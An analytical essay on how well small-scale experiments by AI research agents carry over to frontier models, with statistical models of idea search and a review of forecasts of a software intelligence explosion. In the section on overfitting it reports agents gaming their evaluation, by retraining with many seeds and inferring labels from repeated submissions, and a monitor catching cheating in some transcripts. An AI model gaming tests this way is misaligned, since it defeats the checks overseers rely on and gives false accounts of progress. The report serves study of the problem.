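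The clearest failure of transfer comes from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

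Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They searched for methods using a dataset of chat preferences, and their best one also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and on code, where it scored 0.47. The second method the team tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

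The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the method the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78 in the small tests. The method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tried on the production system.

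The method that failed looks for errors in the weak model's labels by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they only asked the model to choose between two answers in a single token. The dataset and training system had changed along with the model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of scale. It is still realistic, because a developer who adopts an idea from a small run usually changes all three.

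A later study had better results. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The best methods still worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 also worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Since that solution needed only about 2,000 training examples, the agent could test ideas on the large model itself, and the results didn't have to transfer from a smaller one. This isn't possible for a new architecture that requires pretraining from scratch.

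### How much a larger search can gain

Anthropic suggests that the sheer number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas before the results are in. A simple calculation shows when this could work. Give each idea a true value $V$ at large scale and a score $S$ in a small run, both measured in standard deviations from the average idea. Assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, so that an idea with score $S$ has an expected true value of $\rho S$. A developer who tests $N$ independent ideas and picks the one with the highest score then gets, on average,

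$$E[V_{\text{picked}}]=\rho\,E[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)].$$

The expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws is about 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Pairs of ideas ranked correctly | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

If small-run results have a correlation of 0.3 with results at frontier scale, an agent that tests 1,000 ideas instead of 10 roughly doubles the value of its pick. A test with a correlation of 0.8 gives a better pick from only 10 ideas than the weaker test gives from 1,000. The agent would have to screen nearly 30,000 ideas with the weaker test to match it.

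Running many small tests can still be the better choice if a more accurate test takes much more compute. If it takes 10,000 times as much, ten of those tests use as much compute as 100,000 small ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between small-run and frontier-scale results, the top scorer among 100,000 ideas is expected to be about 1.3 standard deviations better than the average idea at frontier scale.

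The best-scoring idea's small-run score is a poor guide to its value. If the correlation between score and value is 0.3, the best of 1,000 ideas scores 3.24 standard deviations above average but is worth only 0.97 above average, on average. Both figures are measured from the average idea, not the current recipe. Karpathy's agent kept only 3% of its changes, so the average idea is probably well below a tuned recipe. If it is one standard deviation below, the best-scoring idea is on average no improvement at all.

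The ideas in a real search also aren't independent. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents no starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, and a thousand variations on one approach are worth much less than a thousand different ideas. But agents can also learn from earlier results, which makes later ideas better than random draws. CFDN took four agents several revisions, and the last revision started from a version that had made retrieval worse. When Liu and colleagues removed the agents' scientific backgrounds, the best design in 80 proposals scored about half as high. They ran each version of the search only once, so part of the difference may be luck.

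Nobody knows how closely small-run results correlate with large-run results in any of these searches, because none of these projects reports training a sample of rejected ideas at the larger size. DataDecide's results imply a correlation of about 0.8 for datasets over a modest increase in compute.

### Good ideas that score badly

Under the normal model, an idea that scores poorly in a small run is unlikely to be excellent at scale. Suppose instead that one idea in 1,000 is worth 10 standard deviations in a large model but scores, on average, one standard deviation below the mean in a small one. A pool of 1,000 ideas has a 63% chance of containing at least one such idea. But each has only about a 0.003% chance of getting the top score, compared with 1.5% in a pool of 10, because it has more ideas to beat. If the correlation between small-run score and worth at scale is 0.3 for the other ideas,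 the top scorer is still worth about 0.97 standard deviations on average, while a perfect test would find an idea worth about 7.5.

Some ideas that fail in small runs may work at larger scale. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered web text beat filtered text only at high compute. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, which were too weak for them, but these ideas might work on more capable models.

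A fat tail can also make a large search more valuable than the normal model suggests. If the same rare ideas scored 5 standard deviations above the mean in small runs, a search of 1,000 ideas would usually find one if the pool contained one. The expected value of the pick would be about 6.7, compared with only about 0.6 for a search of 10. The transformer seems to have been an idea of this kind, since its advantage over the LSTM was already large in tiny models. Whether it is worth screening many ideas depends largely on whether the best remaining ones are more like the transformer or unfiltered text.

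### Overfitting to the proxy

An agent that keeps every change that improves the score will keep some that do nothing. Suppose that no change has any effect and scores differ only by chance. The first changed version has a one-in-two chance of beating the original, the next has a one-in-three chance of beating the best so far, and so on. The expected number of kept changes after $n$ trials is

$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{n+1}\approx\ln(n+1)-0.42,$$

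which is about 4 for 83 trials and 6 for 700. In one of Karpathy's searches the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, according to Garry's List, and in the longer one it kept 20 of 700. Both numbers are well above what chance would produce, but a few of those changes may still have been worthless. One certainly looks that way. A reader in a thread posted by simonpure noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137.

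Gains can also be real but specific to short runs. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a 10.5-hour session in which an agent lowered the loss by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, which lets a model make more updates in a five-minute run. But Karpathy had cut the training time of a 26-layer nanochat model from 2.91 to 2.76 hours by raising the batch size to a million tokens. Copying the agent's setting to that larger model would probably have slowed its training. Some of the session's other gains did not reappear in the next session.

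A fixed time limit also ties the results to one machine, because a faster chip fits more training into five minutes. And the limit favors changes that help early. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion asked what would happen if the agent chose a number format that was faster at first but stopped the model from improving later. The reinforcement learning recipes that improve quickly but level off at low performance pose the same problem.

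Reusing one test set causes a similar error. If 100 variants are equally good and each answers 1,000 questions with about 50% accuracy, the best will score about 4 percentage points too high by luck alone, assuming independent errors. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit answers as often as they liked, and some agents deliberately exploited this. One trained models with many seeds, kept the best and used it to train the next generation. Others changed one answer at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about 10 over hundreds of hours of work.

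Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught cheating. In the later study, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. ASI-Arch checks for a different fault, in which a design gives the model access to the tokens it should be predicting. The system discards any model whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline's, and at the second stage it checks that changing later tokens has no effect on earlier ones. The 10% rule is crude because it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

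### Repeated runs, several sizes and staged promotion

The easiest remedy is to train again with fresh seeds before believing a result. This takes runs away from new ideas, but it can be worth it. Suppose that a small-run score without any noise would have a correlation of 0.6 with large-scale value, and that the noise in one run has three times the variance of the real differences between ideas. A single run then has a correlation of 0.3. An agent with 1,000 runs could use them in several ways:

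| Use of 1,000 runs | Correlation | Expected value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ideas, one run each | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 250 ideas, 4 runs each | 0.45 | 1.28 |
| 100 ideas, 10 runs each | 0.53 | 1.32 |
| 10 ideas, 100 runs each | 0.59 | 0.91 |

Judging by these invented numbers, an agent with noisy tests should try fewer ideas and test each one more times. Repeats can't raise the correlation above 0.6, though, because the remaining error comes from real differences between small and large models. Fresh test questions have the same limit, since they show whether an agent has overfitted the old ones but not whether its idea works at scale. Anthropic recommends letting agents test on several datasets during the search, which would make tricks specific to one dataset less rewarding.

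Testing at several sizes addresses scale more directly. Karpathy accepts a change to nanochat only if it works at every depth. The program calculates settings such as the learning rate from the depth, and a change to such a formula is more likely to carry over to other sizes than a number tuned for one model.

Developers can also fit a slope to an idea's advantage and favor ideas that improve with compute, but slopes are noisy. Suppose an agent measures the advantage at two budgets a factor of 100 apart, with the same error at each, and extrapolates in a straight line against the logarithm of compute to a budget 10,000 times the larger one. The forecast is three times the second measurement minus twice the first, so its error is about 3.6 times that of one measurement. An agent that ranked 1,000 ideas by slope would mostly pick ones whose slopes were inflated by measurement error. Developers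 would do better to fit slopes to ideas that have already held up in repeated runs, plus some that theory gives them reason to expect will improve with scale.

Staged promotion, as in ASI-Arch, combines these methods by giving larger tests to a shrinking group of ideas. Karpathy expects frontier labs to do this with teams of agents. Even a weak first stage can be useful. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 ideas in small runs whose results have a correlation of 0.3 with the ideas' true value. If it promotes the best 10 and larger runs reveal their true value, the best of those is worth about 2.3 standard deviations more than the average idea. Choosing the small-run winner without larger runs gives 0.97, and larger runs on 10 random ideas give 1.54. Most of the benefit comes from having several candidates to choose from at the larger size. Liu and colleagues reported results at 1.3 billion parameters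 for only one new design from their search, and Wen and colleagues tried only one method in production, so their larger tests could confirm or reject a choice but not find a better one.

Promotion can't recover an idea rejected in the first stage. A developer could reserve some of the larger runs for ideas picked at random, including ones with poor scores. This would occasionally recover a good idea, but its main use would be to measure the correlation between small-run and large-run results. Testing 20 random ideas at both sizes would give a standard error of about 0.2 if the true correlation is 0.3, which is precise enough to distinguish a test that hardly works from one that works well. The stress tests used for hyper-connections could be part of the same stage.

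## Research taste and experiment compute in forecasts of automated AI research

If AI systems could do all of AI research, not just screen ideas, a company could run a huge number of AI researchers, and each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more of them. Forecasters call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster while total compute stays fixed. The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the compute for tests would not grow with the number of researchers. The strength of this objection depends on how far good judgment and small experiments can replace large experiments.

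### Labor and compute as inputs to research

Forecasters usually borrow a formula from economics. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithms improve as

$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda},\qquad F(K,L)=\left[\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is research labor (human or AI) and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The weight $\gamma$ is the importance of compute relative to labor.

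$\rho$ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote it as the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma=1/(1-\rho)$. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes its costs will use about $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. When $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the two are complements, and unlimited labor with compute fixed at today's level would make research only $\gamma^{1/\rho}$ times as fast as it is now, if we measure both inputs relative to today's levels.

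Tom Davidson calculates this ceiling with $\gamma=0.5$ in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table also shows the speedup from 900 times as much labor.

| $\rho$ | Elasticity $\sigma$ | Speedup from 900 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 6 |
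| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 30 | none |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson. Epoch AI used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion would soon run out of compute.

An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, so a single speedup is not enough. Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. With compute fixed, the condition for progress to accelerate without limit is then $\phi+\lambda>1$ when $\sigma$ is above 1, $\phi+(1-\gamma)\lambda>1$ when $\sigma$ is exactly 1, and $\phi>1$ when $\sigma$ is below 1. If $\phi$ were above 1, a fixed team of humans could also have started an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

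### Tests that grow with the frontier

The formula treats a FLOP of experiment compute as equally useful however large the frontier models are. But if some ideas behave differently in large models, a test that was informative five years ago may be too small today. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, which replaces experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments:

$$E=x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

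The ratio is the number of full frontier runs that the research compute could support. The factor $x$ is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, $x$ is 1,000.

This version implies a very different past and future supply of tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a company starts with enough experiment compute for ten frontier runs a year, and that this compute grows 3.3-fold a year while the compute used in each frontier run grows 4.5-fold. If a useful test takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run, the company can run 1,000 tests in the first year.

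| Years from now | Tests a year, if a useful test stays the same size | Tests a year, if it always takes 1% of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 730 |
| 3 | 36,000 | 390 |
| 5 | 390,000 | 210 |

To keep running 1,000 tests a year, the company would have to get better at extrapolating. By the fifth year, each test could use only 0.21% of a frontier run's compute, so researchers would be extrapolating across a factor of about 470 instead of 100. These growth rates can't continue indefinitely, because within eight years a single frontier run would need more compute than the company has for all its experiments.

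In a software intelligence explosion, neither total compute nor the largest possible run grows, so the number of near-frontier tests researchers can run stays constant instead of falling. But better algorithms don't increase that number. An algorithm that is twice as efficient can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, but a test that uses 1% of the largest run's compute still needs the same amount of compute.

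The conclusion changes if tests only have to reach a fixed level of ability. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many tests as well as twice as many AI researchers. Since doubling both inputs doubles $F$, the equation becomes

$$\dot A\propto A^{\phi}\,(A)^{\lambda}=A^{\phi+\lambda},$$

and progress accelerates when $\phi+\lambda>1$, even if labor and compute are strong complements. The size of a useful test can therefore matter more than the elasticity of substitution.

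### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed with the price of compute relative to wages.

| Data used | $\sigma$ with compute as the input | $\sigma$ with near-frontier tests as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
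| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the first version, labor and compute look like good substitutes, because companies bought far more compute per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages. In the second version, the price of a near-frontier test rose faster than wages because frontier runs grew so quickly. Companies kept paying for the tests anyway, which suggests that they had no good substitute. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more tests.

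Whitfill and Wu describe the other rows as qualitatively similar to the first. This is true of the second version. In the first version, however, calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate to 0.89, and a value below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

The second version has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This made the number of near-frontier tests constant in their data unless extrapolation improved. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as the control and, divided by three, inside compute per employee. After it cancels, the estimate depends only on whether, for a given amount of training compute, companies had fewer employees when compute was relatively cheap. They didn't, but this is little evidence of what a researcher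 could achieve with fewer large tests.

The one-third ratio came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio. A different constant ratio would not change the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the decade could bias it badly.

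One reason to still take the second version seriously is that adding training compute to the regression changed the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero. If raw compute were the right input, the elasticity should not have changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

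Other forecasts make assumptions that avoid the question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding researchers would not speed it up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but this result does not show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent one.

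The difference already matters in practice because AI is increasing research labor faster than hiring could. METR (2026) infers from an eightfold rise in code output that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. If near-frontier tests are the bottleneck, much of that extra work will only make researchers wait longer for chips.

### The case that the bottleneck is weak

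Davidson thinks $\rho$ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, higher than nearly all estimates from other industries. Those estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize to use whatever they have in abundance, which fast AI researchers might do in days.

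The economic estimates also count workers without accounting for gains in their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was sixfold. Much of this advantage would presumably come from research taste, since better researchers waste fewer experiments. This estimate is only a guess by a few people, but it describes a gain at fixed compute that hiring more average researchers would not provide.

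Davidson lists several ways to get more from the same chips, such as designing experiments better, stopping bad runs early and testing ideas at a smaller scale. A company could also work on problems that need little experiment compute, such as the software that lets a model use tools. Researchers can choose whichever route is least limited by compute, whereas the production function assumes that a shortage of one input holds back everything.

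One of Davidson's two objections to the argument about near-frontier tests is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the frontier, which means that $x$ grows in Whitfill and Wu's formula. The evidence for this is mixed because $x$ varies with the kind of idea. Small runs would have been enough to correct the Kaplan rule, but MiniMax's small hybrids showed little sign of the large model's weakness in reasoning. Researchers could raise $x$ by finding better measurements, but they would need some large runs to check those measurements.

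Davidson also argues that the supply of near-frontier tests has fallen sharply over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a strong objection to the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which labor can't replace tests at all. It is weaker against milder versions, because the number of researchers also grew quickly. Researchers may also have been finding fewer new ideas without measured progress slowing, if most of the measured gain came from old ideas that became more valuable with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue.

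Despite the long list of arguments, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion in which effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* forecasts that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. After adjusting for compute bottlenecks, it gives about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate, at least initially.

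### What researchers at AI companies expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee being replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Labor would increase 900-fold, while compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

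| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Effect of running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 5% faster |
| 2 | about 3 times | more than the 1.5 to 2 times from having no bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times as fast |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15 to 20% faster |

The last column covers only the experimental part of a project. People who do this work disagree widely on the central question, with estimates ranging from 5% to tenfold. One researcher warned that many small experiments would be of limited value if their results did not carry over to larger models, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

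The overall estimates are also too wide to settle the economic dispute. In the earlier table, 900 times the labor gives a speedup of 2 when $\rho$ is −1 and 17 when it is −0.1, so the estimates fit nearly every proposed value. The scenario is easier than a software intelligence explosion because compute continues to grow. The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own contacts and think the five represent researchers who expect fast progress.

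In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini program about five times as fast. With $\rho=-0.2$, fitting the production function to this guess gives compute a weight of about 0.75, rather than the 0.5 that Davidson assumes, and lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 4. Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible. Douglas's guess was offhand, but the ceiling depends heavily on this weight, which nobody has measured well.

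Patel asked why companies don't move more compute from large runs to research if research is short of it. Douglas answered that they have to keep training big models because this gives them information "that you don't get otherwise". A team that keeps improving efficiency at small scale can end up with methods that eventually stop scaling, and it won't know which ones until it tries them at large scale. So a large run is also an experiment, even when the company intends to release the model. An automated laboratory that spent its whole compute budget on small tests would lose this check.

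### Taste in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes the AI Futures Model, a forecast in which taste plays a much larger role. The model defines research taste as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It predicts when AI will automate coding, then when AI will match the best human researcher's taste, and finally how quickly AI will improve once humans no longer contribute.

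The model multiplies taste $T$ by experiment throughput $X$ to get research effort, which raises software efficiency $S$:

$$\dot S=S^{1-\beta}\,T\,X$$

A larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Faster coding raises throughput, but less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. Taste has no such limit in the equation. Doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments, because each experiment is twice as valuable on average.

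AI taste grows as a power of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. With training compute and throughput both fixed, taste is proportional to $S^m$ for some exponent $m$, so

$$\dot S\propto S^{1-\beta+m}.$$

Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. The project calls this a taste-only singularity because it needs neither faster coding nor more chips. If ten times the effective compute doubles an AI's taste, $m$ is about 0.3, so progress would accelerate if $\beta$ were 0.2 and slow down if it were 0.4. The fastest takeoffs in the project's simulations usually involve a taste-only singularity. In other simulations, progress stalls until the company gets more compute.

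In the model, a method's gain doesn't depend on scale. Software efficiency is a single number that multiplies training compute, so an idea that halves the compute needed for a small run also halves it for a frontier run. Throughput doesn't depend on the size of the frontier run either. Better taste therefore means finding more good ideas per experiment, and the model includes no separate skill of judging which small-run results will hold up at scale. $\beta$ may capture some of the difficulty of making that judgment. If past ideas became harder to find partly because useful tests kept getting larger, a $\beta$ fitted to the past would be too pessimistic for a period when frontier runs stopped growing.

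Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, puts the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, compared with the AI Futures Model's 26%. His estimate is higher partly because the model leaves out a possible shift toward research that needs less experiment compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate research taste from engineering. It criticizes the AI Futures Model because changing one assumption about how AI abilities grow can move the model's forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

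### Whether scale dependence helps or starves taste

If small runs were a perfect guide to large ones, taste would matter only for deciding what to test. When they are a poor guide, researchers also need judgment to interpret the results. Suppose a researcher's judgment of an idea has a correlation of 0.5 with its true value at scale, and that errors in judgment are independent of errors in the small run. Under the normal model used earlier for agent searches, the best combination of the two has these correlations:

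| Small run alone | Small run and judgment together | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 3% |

The expected value of the best pick rises by the same percentage, so the same judgment is worth far more when small runs are misleading. An expert might know that repeated mixing in hyper-connections becomes riskier with depth, or that a strict data filter will leave too little text for a large run. Some of this knowledge comes from theory, without a large run.

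Researchers develop taste partly by learning from results, and they most need results from large runs, which are expensive. Someone who has seen a hundred ideas succeed or fail at scale has a basis for judging the next one. If a company runs 20 large tests a year, a million copies of an AI researcher there would still have only 20 new results a year to learn from. They could analyze those results more thoroughly than people do and read every old experiment log, but they couldn't learn about failures that had not yet occurred in a large run.

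Taste also goes out of date as models grow, because judgment formed on one generation may not suit the next. This problem would be milder if compute were fixed, because the largest runs would stay about the same size and old results would remain relevant for longer, though new designs could still behave in unfamiliar ways. The AI Futures Model ties taste to effective compute rather than to the number of results from large runs. This amounts to assuming that a generally more capable AI also judges experiments better. If taste depends mainly on feedback from large runs, the loop that drives the model's fastest scenarios would be weaker.

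AI research taste seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. This doesn't show whether the model can predict results at a larger scale.

The same paper reports that METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model and counted the cost of both the AI and the experiments. The agents found cheap improvements at first. Their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than progress from spending on human labor, so at least in that test, more searching did not make up for a lack of better ideas.

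### Progress when compute stops growing

Scale dependence also changes what past progress implies about a future with fixed compute. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms compare the usual estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, with an estimate for compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. For that case, the first version of the Gundlach paper implies a halving time of about 13 months.

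This difference is large enough to reverse a forecast. In Tadepalli's model, one condition for an explosion is that efficiency grows faster than research labor, which has recently grown by about 0.86 a year in logarithmic terms. The baseline ratio of efficiency growth to labor growth is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. A halving time of 8 months would give a ratio of 1.21, and 13 months would give 0.74. These ratios are only illustrative, because Tadepalli relies mainly on the compute needed to run models, not to train them. But they show why uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the forecast, more than all the other inputs combined.

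Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how progress could stall. Suppose capability is $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T=100$, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising $A$ further has no effect. If compute later doubles, an $A$ of 200 gives 40,000, while an $A$ of 100 gives only 20,000. An automated laboratory with fixed compute could keep inventing better algorithms, but it could not benefit from them or check that they worked until it had more chips.

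However, the historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so they had good reason to develop methods that worked well at larger scale. With fixed compute, they would look for methods that worked best at the size they could already train. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid self-improvement could still happen this way. This seems more plausible for a company with frontier-scale compute than for one limited to tiny runs, because the first company could test its ideas at the size where it planned to use them, although only in a limited number of runs.

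Forethought also points out that higher compute may make new ideas useful. In this view, each level of compute has its own pool of methods that first become useful there, and researchers gradually use up each pool. An intelligence explosion that began when the largest runs used $10^{32}$ FLOPs might draw on many ideas that nobody could have recognized at $10^{27}$. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to how fast automated researchers could make progress, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

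Forethought concludes that limiting the size of training runs would slow AI more than earlier estimates suggest, because many improvements would lose much of their value below the limit. It is more doubtful about plans to keep scaling compute while holding back research on algorithms, because larger runs would make the best ideas easy to recognize, even for researchers with little research taste.
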